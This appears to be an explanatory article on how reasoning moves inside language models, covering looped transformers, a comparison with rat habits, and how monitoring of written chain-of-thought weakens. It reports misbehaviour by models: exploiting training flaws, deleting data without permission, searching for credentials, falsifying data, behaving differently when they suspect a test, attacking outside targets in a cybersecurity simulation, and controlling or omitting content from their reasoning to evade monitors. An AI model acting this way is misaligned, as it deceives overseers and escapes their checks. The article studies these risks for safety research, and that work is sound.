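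Among models whose weights are public, they found that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. At a doubling time of 373 days, the no-CoT horizon grows more than sevenfold in three years. Depth and working time are measured on different scales, but extra depth seems unlikely to account for most of the rise. Models have probably also learned to do more with the depth they have.

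### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends its intermediate results through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026. It stores weights for 22 layers and runs them twice. The second pass starts from the results of the first, so the model can do calculations that need up to 44 layers in sequence. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192.

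Looping saves memory for the weights but not much computing time, since running 22 layers twice takes about as much work as running 44 different ones once. Nanbeige's developers found that more than two passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Other designs vary the number of passes from token to token, so the model can use more computation where it helps. In the Universal Transformer, from 2018, after each pass a small trained function outputs a probability of stopping, and the model stops once the sum of these probabilities exceeds a set threshold.

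Extra passes through the same layers could let a model solve longer cases of parity, the odd-or-even problem in Huang and colleagues' proof. Their four layers combined results in pairs and could handle 16 digits. Running those layers twice would give eight rounds of pairing, enough in principle for 256 digits. Parity suits a looped model especially well because every round uses the same operation. A problem whose later steps differ from its earlier ones would need layers that can do both kinds of step.

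Two passes roughly double a looped transformer's opaque serial depth. Because the model still produces an ordinary token after those passes, the depth doesn't keep growing with every token of reasoning, as it would if the model reasoned in vectors instead of words.

The Information, a news site, reported that Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The chief scientist's "factor of two" would fit a model that runs its layers twice, but Raschka points out that it would also fit one with twice as many ordinary layers. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but attributes most of its success to better training methods and data.

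### Better prediction, less writing

A base model is a language model after its main training on large amounts of text and before any fine-tuning. Developers judge how well it predicts text by its perplexity. If the model always gives a probability of one half to the token that actually comes next, its perplexity is 2. If it always gives a quarter, its perplexity is 4. In general, for n tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

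Perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64. Its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4 (lower is better).

In a November 2026 paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey G. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some changes in architecture also help. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. This conclusion is inconvenient for OpenAI, which has relied on reading that reasoning as part of its case that its models are safe.

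One plausible reason for the link is that people often write down a result without the working behind it. An invoice lists a quantity, a price and a total, and the record of a chess game lists the moves but not what the players considered. To predict the total on the invoice, a model has to do the multiplication inside its layers. Training for better prediction therefore rewards unwritten calculation on such text. This training may also give the model more knowledge, which would let it answer some questions with less calculation.

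draganover (2026) reports further evidence in a LessWrong post from 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The perplexity of base models correlates strongly with what the models fine-tuned from them can do without written reasoning. This doesn't show that better prediction is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, with more layers and more training data, and any of these might matter. But developers usually get these changes together, and the resulting model can do more without written reasoning whichever change is responsible.

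Reasoning can therefore move inside a model as the model gets better at predicting text, which is already a main aim of training. Unlike deliberate internalization, this doesn't require a developer to train the model to hide, shorten or remove its written steps. A developer who compares two base models and keeps the one with the lower perplexity will probably also keep the one that can work out more without writing it down, but won't know how much more unless they test for it.

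Ward and colleagues want AI companies to track no-CoT horizons for this purpose, and say their tests are cheap to run. draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' horizons change with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

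## How far does the comparison between habits and internalized reasoning hold?

A rat that presses a lever out of habit and a language model that answers 12 × 34 without writing any steps both do quickly what they once did slowly. Amortization describes both only loosely. Much of what researchers know about habits might not be true of models, so each part of the comparison needs its own evidence.

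### A teacher in the motor cortex

In distillation, one model learns from another's output and can then work without the other model. Rats seem to learn some movements in a similar way. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* (2015), Kawai, Markman and colleagues trained rats to make precisely timed movements and then destroyed the motor cortex, the area of cortex most involved in controlling movement. The rats performed their routines as before, from the first day back at the task. But rats that lost their motor cortex before training never learned such a routine. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex "tutors" deeper parts of the brain.

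Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, found one place where the brain keeps what it learns. Their rats earned water by pressing a lever twice, about 0.7 seconds apart, and over a month or so each rat developed its own routine to fill the gap. The researchers silenced roughly half of the cells that carry signals from the treated parts of the motor cortex to the dorsolateral striatum (DLS). Rats treated this way before training failed to master the task in 30,000 trials, while untreated rats needed about 18,600 on average. The treatment made no difference in rats that already knew the task. But when the researchers silenced the cells that carry signals from the thalamus to the DLS, trained rats went back to ordinary lever presses and could not relearn the routine.

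Murray and Escola (2020), in *Remembrance of things practiced with fast and slow learning*, offer an explanation. They model a cell in the striatum that adds up two inputs:

Output = +1 if C + T is greater than 0, otherwise −1

C is the total input from the motor cortex and T is the total input from the thalamus. The cortical synapses learn quickly from errors, changing only when the output is wrong or narrowly right. The thalamic synapses learn slowly, regardless of errors or rewards. They strengthen a little each time the same input and output occur together, so they gradually pick up the responses the cell has already learned through its cortical synapses.

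In a simplified example, the first lesson sets C to 1, and each repetition adds 0.1 to T. Later, learning other things pushes C down to −1. If the rat had practised the movement 5 times by then, T is 0.5 and the total is −0.5, so the cell gives the wrong output. If it had practised 20 times, T is 2 and the total is 1, so the output is still right. The extra practice brought no visible improvement at the time, but it protected the skill and gradually gave the thalamic input more control. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes this as a fast pathway teaching a slow one, and proposes that a similar mechanism might turn goal-directed actions into habits.

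This is the closest biological parallel to distillation, and it holds fairly well. In both cases the student learns from the teacher's output and needs no reward of its own. The teacher also has to be right before the student learns much from it. Murray and Escola slowed learning in the thalamic pathway so that it wouldn't reinforce early mistakes, and Yu and colleagues kept only the answers that a majority of their model's attempts agreed on. One difference is that the rat's two pathways have separate synapses, whereas Yu and colleagues retrained the same weights that had produced the written reasoning.

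The comparison also draws on motor skills, which are not the same as habits. An animal that can perform a movement without its motor cortex may still take into account what the movement achieves. Some skills also continue to depend on the cortex. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015), Guo, Graves and colleagues trained mice to reach for a food pellet, grab it and eat it. When the researchers suddenly switched off the cortex, the mice could not start the movement or froze partway through. Grasping a pellet takes dexterity, which Kawai and colleagues had deliberately kept out of their task.

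Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, found another limit. Six rats practised one sequence of three lever presses until it was automatic. After losing their motor cortex, all but one regained their old performance within a few days. Seven other rats had learned to follow lights that showed which lever to press next, or to repeat a sequence the lights had just shown. After the same loss, their success fell to about chance, and they had not fully recovered a month later. When rats practised a fixed sequence alongside the light-guided task, even the fixed sequence came to depend on the motor cortex.

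Mizes and colleagues think that deeper circuits can take over a sequence only if each movement reliably predicts the next. In the light-guided task, a press no longer predicted the next one, because any of several could follow it. This may also be why stepwise internalization worked on multiplication but Heddaya and colleagues gained little from it on competition mathematics, where the next step is much harder to predict. But competition solutions are also much longer, so predictability may not be the reason.

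### What practice stores

*Investigating habits* describes a classic experiment in which rats start in the south arm of a plus-shaped maze and turn right to find food in the east arm. The experimenters then start them in the north arm, so the food is on their left. Rats that have learned the food's location turn left. Overtrained rats may turn right, as they did in training, and end up in the west arm. In another old experiment, researchers moved the food and the end wall of a familiar maze closer to the start, and well-trained animals ran past the food and into the wall.

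These animals had stored a response, or a sequence of responses, that no longer suited the situation. Scientists disagree about the form of what is stored. Recordings show relatively few cells in the DLS that respond to a particular pairing of cue and action, and *Investigating habits* proposes that a habit is partly a sequence of actions that the brain has combined into one unit.

A model with internalized reasoning has stored a way of calculating, so it can solve new problems, which a stored response can't do. GPT-2 Small, with its 117 million parameters, can't have learned to multiply nine-digit numbers by storing the answers, because there are about 810 million billion pairs of them. The rows of 0s and 1s that Huang and colleagues used have more than a billion possible versions, and their method calls for testing on newly drawn rows.

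The comparison fails on this point for individual answers. A model that had memorized only "12 × 34 = 408" would be more like the rat that always turns right. But a model might also run a calculation that doesn't suit the situation.

### A devaluation test for models

Experimenters could test whether internalized reasoning behaves like a habit much as they test rats. They would train a model on base-ten addition until it gave answers without writing any steps, then tell it in the prompt to add in base nine. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. The units, 7 + 2, make nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, giving 100. An answer of 89 would show that the model was still using the old rule, since base nine has no digit 9.

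A wrong answer means little if the model never understood base nine. The experimenters would have to check that the model could do base-nine sums before training, and that it still understood the new rule afterwards, for instance by asking what number follows 28 in base nine (the answer is 30). They would also need to compare short and long training, and give no feedback during the test, as in the experiments on rats.

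A new base changes which answer is right, whereas devaluation changes whether the animal wants the outcome. The base-nine test is therefore closer to the reversed rule that overtrained mice failed to follow. A test closer to devaluation would keep the arithmetic the same and tell the model not to answer when the sum is above 80.

Researchers have used parts of this design. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, and separately checked that the model could count in each base. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) used the same bases. Both papers compare a familiar rule with an unfamiliar one, but neither first trains a model to answer directly.

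In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one rule and tested it on another. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Some copies of the model were trained by supervised fine-tuning, where they imitated example answers. Others were trained by reinforcement learning, which favours the model's own attempts that earn a reward. Supervised fine-tuning lowered success under the new rule from 11.5 to 3.4 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0 per cent. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Supervised fine-tuning reduced its share of correct moves from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent, while reinforcement learning increased it to 91.8 per cent.

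Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attributed the habit-like behavior of models trained by copying to unvarying training prompts, rather than to copying itself or the absence of reward. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and trained models on the correct moves without any reasoning. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test prompts assigned numbers to them, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. The researchers also scored the models a second way, showing them the new instructions but accepting only the old words. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

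| Model | Training | Old words | New numbers | New numbers in the prompt, old words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Answers only | 98 | 0 | 93 |
| Qwen | Answers only, varied words | 91 | 89 | 0 |
| Qwen | Written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 3 |
| Llama | Answers only | 92 | 0 | 90 |
| Llama | Answers only, varied words | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| Llama | Written reasoning | 99 | 43 | 32 |

The models trained only on answers could still solve the puzzles, but they kept using the old words when the prompt told them not to. They had mostly followed the new instructions early in training, but lost this ability as training went on. Similarly, rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after long training.

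Lin and colleagues largely fixed the problem by using random words for the four moves and changing them between training examples, so that the correct output depended on the instructions. Rats also stay sensitive to devaluation for longer when they train on two actions with two different foods. Varied training may therefore help preserve flexibility in both cases, though probably through different mechanisms.

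Varying the training examples did not solve every problem. In the card game, models trained on answers with varied card values did well when the jack, queen and king were all worth 5 or 7, but succeeded only about 10 per cent of the time when the cards were worth 12, a number larger than any in training. Models trained with written reasoning succeeded about 84 per cent of the time with the value of 12, even though these cards had always been worth 10 in their training. The models trained on answers read the new rule but often couldn't carry out the calculation it called for.

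The comparison with habits therefore holds in part, and depends on the training data. Lin and colleagues' answer-only models had not first learned to write out their steps, so a model with internalized reasoning might behave differently. Their result still suggests that such a model would risk answering 89 if all its training prompts used base ten. Tsilivis and colleagues' clock experiments also give some reason for concern, because networks that had internalized the steps did worse on unfamiliar sequences than networks that wrote the steps out.

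### Can the older mode come back?

In 2012, Kyle Smith, Ann Graybiel and colleagues at MIT showed that a habit can stop almost at once. They trained rats in a T-shaped maze with a different reward at each end, until the rats ran left on cue even for a reward they no longer wanted. The researchers then used light to switch off the infralimbic cortex, one of the areas that lesion studies link to habits. *Investigating habits* reports that runs to the unwanted reward fell by about half.

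The rats soon formed a new habit of running right every time, even when the cue signaled left. Switching off the infralimbic cortex once more broke the new habit, and the rats immediately went back to running left on cue. In MIT's *How the brain controls our habits*, Smith says the first habit "was never really forgotten".

Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, switched off the same area in mice only at the moment the animals pressed a lever. The mice again adjusted to a change in what pressing achieved. Silencing the DLS also restores goal-directed behaviour, so a habit seems to suppress this older way of choosing without erasing it.

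In the last stage of stepwise internalization, by contrast, the loss covers only the answer, so nothing in the training preserves the model's ability to write the steps. The model uses the same weights to answer with or without written steps, so adjusting them for one could damage the other. The ability might still survive, just as people can remember long multiplication after years of using a calculator.

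There is little direct evidence on whether a model can still write out its reasoning after training meant to remove the written steps. The network that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on a mixture of long and short reasoning could still write out every step, but this shows only that developers can keep both modes if they train for both. A simple test would be to give an internalized model a question and the first line of the working, then see whether it continues correctly. Researchers could also check whether the steps it writes are the ones it now uses to reach its answers.

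Developers can keep a copy of a model's old weights, which is impossible with an animal's brain. Loading that copy restores the written reasoning exactly but loses everything the model has learned since. In the infralimbic experiments, by contrast, the rats changed how they chose without their brains returning to an earlier state.

### When learning happens, and what from

A driver who takes the same turn every morning strengthens the habit each time, whether or not she means to. Similarly, in Murray and Escola's model, each repetition slightly strengthens the thalamic input, even long after the movement looks perfect.

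The comparison fails on timing because most language models learn nothing lasting from use. A model's weights stay fixed between training runs, so answering 12 × 34 a million times for users doesn't make it any quicker at the problem. Text earlier in a conversation can affect the model's next answer, but only while that text remains available to it. Developers can collect a model's answers and train a later version on them, which resembles practice but happens in separate rounds. This has a practical advantage, since developers know when a model's weights change and can test it before and after, whereas a person's habit can grow unnoticed.

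The learning signal is more alike. Fine-tuning tries to make −log p small, where p is the probability that the model gives to the next token in the training example. The model gets its probabilities from a score for each possible token. From the slope of −log p, training pushes these scores in proportion to:

Push on the token in the example = 1 − p

Push on any other token = −(that token's probability)

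In the repetition account, taking an action strengthens its habit in proportion to the action prediction error, 1 − H, where H is the habit's current strength. The habits for all other actions weaken in proportion to their own strengths. The error used to train a language model on written text has the same form. If the model gives the target token a probability of 0.65, the error for that token is 0.35, and at 0.96 it is 0.04. Neither formula includes a reward. A brain adjusts synapses and a model adjusts weights across many layers, so the two may learn very different things from the same kind of error.

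An animal learns from its own actions, while a model in fine-tuning learns from tokens in examples that a developer chose, even if the model wrote them earlier. Developers can also discard bad examples before training, a step with no equivalent in the striatum. Reward makes an animal more likely to repeat what worked, and a person can decide what to practise, but neither reward nor choice can remove a bad repetition after it happens.

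How well imitation training carries over to other tasks can depend heavily on the choice of examples. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on twelve other reasoning tasks. A Qwen model averaged 33.8 before training and 43.8 after reinforcement learning. Imitation did worse than reinforcement learning when the model saw one correct solution per problem, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When the model imitated the same total number of solutions, about 138,000, it did about as well as with reinforcement learning. About 98,000 of these solutions had wrong final answers, though their earlier steps may still have been useful. When a tenth of the solutions came from a stronger model, imitation did better than reinforcement learning.

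Larger sets of solutions also contained more of the rarer methods, and Hou and colleagues found that these methods helped on the other tasks. While more practice at one lever makes a rat less flexible, more examples can make a model more flexible if they bring in new ways of solving a problem. Their models still wrote out their reasoning, so it isn't clear whether the rarer methods would help a model that answers directly.

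### Explaining a practised answer

In 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report the thoughts they attend to while doing a task. With practice, they stop attending to the intermediate steps and can no longer report them. Someone new to alphabet arithmetic can say that they worked out A + 3 by going through B, C and D. After a dozen sessions, they may be able to say only that D came to mind. Their report then can't show whether they remembered the answer or counted too fast to notice.

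Rats can't report their deliberation, but they show an outward sign of it when they turn their heads both ways at a junction. *Investigating habits* describes stronger DLS activity on runs without these head movements. The difference appeared at the start of the run, before the rat reached the junction. When the rats' behaviour changed after the devaluation test, they slowed down and looked both ways more often. When a response becomes automatic, whether in a rat or in a model that learns to answer directly, an observer loses a visible sign of deliberation.

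The resemblance is weaker than it looks because a model's written reasoning works differently from a person's inner speech. When a model writes "48 + 360", the text is part of the calculation, even if it doesn't show everything the model is doing. A person who thinks aloud is usually describing thoughts that would continue without the description.

When asked afterwards how they reached an answer, people and models may both describe a method they didn't use. A practised person can describe the method they learned at school without knowing whether they still use it. A model can also write out a textbook method after giving a direct answer. Bai and colleagues studied a small network that had learned multiplication from written steps but grouped the digits differently inside its layers. If a language model did the same and then wrote out the steps from its training, the arithmetic would be correct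 but would not describe how the model reached its answer.

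## What can still be monitored when reasoning is no longer written?

Monitoring an AI agent's written reasoning is useful only if the reasoning exists and is related to what the agent does. Training can remove the text, and a model can describe a method it didn't use.

### Why the text might be worth reading

The main argument for reading written reasoning comes from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about forty researchers at AI companies, universities and government bodies. They point out that models often write phrases such as "Let's hack" before they exploit a flaw in their training or manipulate data. A monitor that finds such a phrase can block the action, have the model try again, or alert a person.

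They expect the text to be informative partly because a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, since it can't fit a long chain of dependent steps into one forward pass. Models also learn to write from human language, so people can usually understand what they write. The worst things an AI agent might do, such as copying itself out of a company's computers unnoticed, probably take a lot of planning. If all of this is true, the planning will appear in the text.

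Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This lets monitors catch some misbehaviour, but the tendency can disappear if training changes.

Internalized reasoning weakens the first argument by raising how hard a task must be before a model has to write out its reasoning. Some calculations are still too long for one forward pass. But suppose a harmful plan would take a skilled person 20 minutes to work out. A model with a no-CoT time horizon of 3 minutes would probably have to write some of it down, while one with a horizon of 40 minutes might not. (The 40-minute figure is AISI's measurement of Astra on mathematics alone, and planning may be harder to do without writing.) Korbak and colleagues warned that as models became able to do more internally, fewer tasks would force them to write.

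Other kinds of training weaken other parts of the argument. A model trained to reason in vectors still passes along intermediate results, but people can't read them. Rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep the model's text clear, and rewarding short reasoning may teach the model to skip the steps a monitor needs.

Even a long and correct chain of thought can omit the real reason for a decision. Suppose a model compares two bids for a building contract, and the user has mentioned which firm they expect to win. The model might need a page of arithmetic to add up the costs, but leaning towards that firm takes so little calculation that it can happen inside the model's layers without being written down. A monitor would see sound arithmetic and no mention of the user's expectation.

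Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. For example, an agent that already has permission to delete a company's records can do so with little planning.

### Detecting a hint

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how much a monitor loses when the reasoning is no longer in words. They compared a model that writes its reasoning, a model that answers directly, and two models that reason in vectors, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT. All four started from the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

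The researchers added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". The monitor had to judge whether the model had relied on the hint. To check that judgement, the researchers also asked the question without the hint. A model that answered 980 without the hint and 1020 with it had relied on it, while one that answered 1020 both times had not. In outcome devaluation, experimenters likewise change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes.

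The hints were always correct, which made the monitor's job harder, because a model that gave the hinted answer might have worked it out for itself. When a hint is wrong and the model gives the same answer, it has almost certainly copied the hint, and a monitor only has to compare the two.

At first, the models didn't use the hints consistently. A correct hint lowered the CODI model's accuracy in mathematics from 55.5 to 30.7 per cent. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all the models to use hints, and saved versions during training that relied on hints to different degrees. By the end, every model answered more than 93 per cent of the hinted questions correctly, and its accuracy without hints had barely changed.

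One monitor was a language model trained to judge whether an answer relied on the hint, using the question and whatever the monitored model wrote. Another was a probe, a small classifier trained on the monitored model's internal activity as it produced its answer. The table gives average detection scores. The score is the chance that the monitor rates an answer that relied on the hint as more suspicious than one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

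| How the model reasons | Mathematics, text monitor | Mathematics, probe | Everyday questions, text monitor | Everyday questions, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| In words | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| In vectors (CODI) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| In vectors (SIM-CoT) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The probe was the most consistent monitor. It was the best or within 0.02 of the best in every case, whether or not the model wrote anything down.

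Written reasoning helped the text monitor in mathematics but not on the multiple-choice questions about common sense. This seems to be because, when the model copies a hint in mathematics, its answer often contradicts its written steps. In one case, the steps led to 80 but the model answered 60. The last step disagreed with the answer in 79 per cent of the cases where the model had relied on the hint, and in 4 per cent of the others.

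On everyday questions, a model can find plausible support for almost any option. The researchers counted a mismatch when the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option. This happened in 26 per cent of the cases that relied on the hint and 7 per cent of the others. When they swapped in reasoning from unrelated questions to create more mismatches, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, so it had evidently been relying on inconsistency. A stronger model that kept its reasoning consistent with a copied answer might be harder to catch, even in mathematics.

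Ferreira and colleagues also tried to turn the vectors back into words. A method called the logit lens shows which tokens a vector would produce if the model had to write at that point. With this extra text, the monitor's score in mathematics rose from 0.81 to 0.89 for both vector models, close to the 0.92 for written reasoning. The text didn't help on everyday questions, where the lens mostly produced fragments. SIM-CoT's own decoding network helped less, and on everyday questions it did little more than repeat the word "People".

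Ferreira and colleagues also tested the monitors on questions from collections they hadn't trained on. In mathematics, the probes still scored between 0.85 and 0.91. On everyday questions, the probe's score fell to 0.88 for the model that answers directly, 0.76 for the one that reasons in words, 0.74 for CODI and 0.53 for SIM-CoT, which is barely better than guessing. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task matters more than the form of reasoning. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but on unfamiliar everyday questions the probe scored lowest on the models that reasoned in vectors.

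Probes can work when there is no reasoning to read, which is encouraging. But a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, whereas a person reading a chain of thought can notice "Let's hack" without having thought to look for it. Probes also need labelled examples, and these had more than a thousand for each task.

A monitor with a score of 0.91 can also raise many false alarms. It might catch roughly 80 per cent of bad answers and wrongly flag 15 per cent of good ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 10 of them bad, it would then catch about 8 and raise about 1,500 false alarms. That might be acceptable if the model just tries again after each alarm, but not if a person has to investigate each one.

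The experiment used one small model and one fairly harmless behaviour that the researchers had trained into it. They didn't test whether the probes would still work after further training that rewarded a model for avoiding detection. The leading models are much larger, and probes may not transfer to behaviour that nobody planned.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Just before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer. The report alarmed several safety researchers because OpenAI had said it wanted to keep its models' reasoning readable.

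Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops but was running it with only a few. The company could then increase the number whenever competition made that attractive. He and others also feared that rival developers would copy the design and develop it further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's hidden depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, looping alone is little cause for alarm, because a model with 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers run once. But Pachocki was describing the model OpenAI was releasing, and Greenblatt was also concerned about later ones. Adding layers makes training slower and more expensive, while adding loops to a finished model could be cheap, if it works. The larger published looped models have mostly used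 only two to four loops, which is some reason to doubt that it would.

Pachocki also said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, supports his claim that monitorability was getting worse. It reports a substantial drop compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In these tests, a monitor has to answer a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced it or whether it tried to cheat on a coding task. The monitor sees the written reasoning, the actions, or both. OpenAI's measure combines two rates:

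Monitorability = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90 per cent of real cases and clears 80 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears none of the innocent cases.

Monitors generally did better when the model wrote more. They did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra writes less and more often writes nothing. When Astra wrote at length, most of that difference disappeared.

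It stayed open in two of the tests. In one, the model answered health questions in which the patient had expressed an opinion. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning made them look independent and, as with the building contract, left out the reason for the answer. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, however, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better than before. Across all the tests, Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone, but monitors that also read the reasoning still did better than those that didn't.

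### Better scores, less visibility

OpenAI released Astra anyway, largely because it seemed to behave better than Sol. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using another model to simulate the software tools' responses. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. It flagged less serious misbehaviour in 13.6 per cent of tasks for Astra and 19.5 per cent for Sol, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

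The two findings are hard to combine because OpenAI's monitoring normally relies on a model's reasoning as well as its actions, so a model that writes less might be flagged less often without behaving any better. This probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because deleting data is visible whatever the model writes. It matters more for subtle misbehaviour. For example, if a model does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its actions alone may not show whether it was trying.

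A model might also behave well because it has recognised a test. In 9.6 per cent of these tasks, Astra wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI removed the tasks where either model had written this and still found about 57 per cent fewer serious flags for Astra. The check is sensible, but it removes only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, so it becomes less informative as models can work out more without writing.

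Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious. In one of its simulations, Astra falsified data in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for Sol. But about half of Apollo's samples from Astra at the highest reasoning setting contained references to being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

### Control over written reasoning

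Written reasoning is more reliable for monitoring if the model has little control over what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* suggests that this was the case in March 2026. The company had built more than 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters.

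Six months later, Astra could follow many of these instructions. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens). Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of them, Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent.

OpenAI doesn't fully understand why control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning. The increase was associated with the ability to work without writing. The company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the written reasoning directly, and that the architecture was not responsible. In a November study, Jeffrey G. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control.

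The ability to write reasoning in lower case falls far short of the ability to hide a plan in it, and a model that follows a user's instruction is not misbehaving. OpenAI treats this control over written reasoning as an early warning. OpenAI and AISI both found that recent models told to evade monitors succeed more often than earlier ones, but OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to write to complete a task.

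That last result supports Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity. For the hardest tasks, the written reasoning still seems to contain what a monitor needs. But the range of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning has grown quickly.

### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI tested Astra before its release and came to similar conclusions. In September, it put Astra's time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the figure too high. The December estimate was higher, at about 40 minutes.

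Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93 per cent of AISI's samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. OpenAI's figures are lower but also show a large rise. By December, AISI had found that recent models in general were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, they still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words, and AISI had no data on how often models do it without being asked.

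AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier models. A reader can generally follow the reasoning, but it contains more phrases with no clear meaning. Some of these would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. AISI has preliminary evidence that the reasoning gets harder to read later in long tasks.

Another problem is that a developer can have readable reasoning that independent testers can't see. Outside users see only a summary of Astra's reasoning, and in AISI's long simulated cybersecurity tasks up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing.

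The written reasoning still helped AISI interpret behavior that would have been hard to explain without it. In one set of simulations, Astra faced a difficult cybersecurity exercise and appeared to have internet access. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, which was true. AISI could therefore say that the result might overstate what Astra would do in the real world, and start follow-up experiments.

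### Was it ever a sound basis for safety?

Some critics think companies should never have relied on written reasoning. Its usefulness depends on how current models happen to work, and developers have strong commercial reasons to change that. They also think readable reasoning makes people feel they understand a model better than they do, and that without it people might take the risks of building more powerful models more seriously.

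The usual reply is that companies would probably build those models anyway, with less oversight. Written reasoning already helps people find cheating, faulty tests and models that suspect they are being tested. It seems odd to give up a tool that works now because it may stop working later. Korbak and colleagues also called this monitoring imperfect, warned that a harmless-looking chain of thought could create a false sense of safety, and recommended it only alongside other methods.

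The critics' case is stronger on what companies will do as monitoring fails. OpenAI's safety cases depended partly on monitorability, and when monitorability fell, the company released the model based on its alignment scores. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, written reasoning will very likely be unable to do the job companies now expect of it. OpenAI hopes to reverse some of the decline, but AISI's measurements point in the same direction as the prediction.

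On balance, a model's written reasoning is worth reading, because doing so takes little effort and sometimes reveals things nobody was looking for. But it isn't enough to establish that a model is safe. A company that calls a model safe because its reasoning looks harmless also has to show that the model couldn't have done harmful reasoning without writing it down.

### Measuring what has gone missing

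Safety researchers were asking for that kind of evidence before Astra. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests of which dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning, so that developers can rule out a catastrophe from a single forward pass. A time horizon in mathematics is only a rough substitute. It would be more useful to measure how well a model can plan an attack or sabotage research without writing out its reasoning.

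Other tests check whether the text a model writes is doing any work. In February 2026, Manqing Liu and colleagues proposed three cheap ones:

- Remove the reasoning. If the model is just as likely to give the same answer, it didn't need the text.
- Reword the reasoning. If the answer changes although the meaning hasn't, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.
- Replace the reasoning with irrelevant text. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used the space to calculate internally, as some models do with filler tokens.

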